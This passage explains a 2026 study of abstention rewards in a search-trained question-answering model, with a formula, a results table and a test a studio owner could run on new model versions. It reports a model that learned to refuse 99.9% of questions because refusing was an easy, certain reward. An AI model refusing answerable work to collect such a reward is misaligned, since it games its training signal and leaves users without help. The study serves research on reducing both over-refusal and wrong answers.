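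A fixed reward for abstaining can make a model refuse far too often. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. When the model started without any training in search, a reward of only 0.05 for abstaining led it to refuse 99.9% of questions. In theory, it should have answered whenever its chance of being right was above 5%. But refusing is much easier to learn than a search with several steps, so the model settled for the small, certain reward before it had learned to search well.

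Their solution sets a different reward for each question. They first measure how often the model answers a question correctly without the option to abstain, and call this share *p*. The basic reward for abstaining is then:

*r* = 1 − *p*^γ

The researchers call γ the "courage" factor. With γ = 0.2, a question the model gets right half the time gives a reward of about 0.13 for abstaining, so the model should try to answer. A question it gets right 5% of the time gives about 0.45 for abstaining, so it should abstain. A further adjustment lowers the reward when the model refuses too often during training and raises it when the model refuses too rarely.

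The table shows results for a version that had first learned from examples how to search. The wrong answers are calculated from the published averages.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct, per 1,000 questions | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 552 | 12 | 436 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 488 | 239 | 273 |
| Set for each question (γ = 0.2) | 529 | 192 | 279 |

The per-question reward removed 157 wrong answers and 23 correct ones. The fixed reward removed slightly more wrong answers but also 64 correct ones. About a third of the answers the improved model gave were still wrong. Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had less predictable effects. When they made up 30% of the data, the model that started without search training refused 52.2% of questions, while the one that had learned from examples refused only 1.8%.

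The model was small and answered encyclopedia questions, so the figures don't carry over to a large agent looking for a sign-up list. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 4.2% on its internal hallucination test, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol (lower is better), but doesn't identify which part of the training made the difference.

The studio owner can't retrain the model, but she can test each new version before relying on it. She could ask for twenty lists in random order, ten that never existed and ten that she knows are in the folder. The test needs both kinds because an agent that reports every list as missing would be right about the first ten but useless to her.
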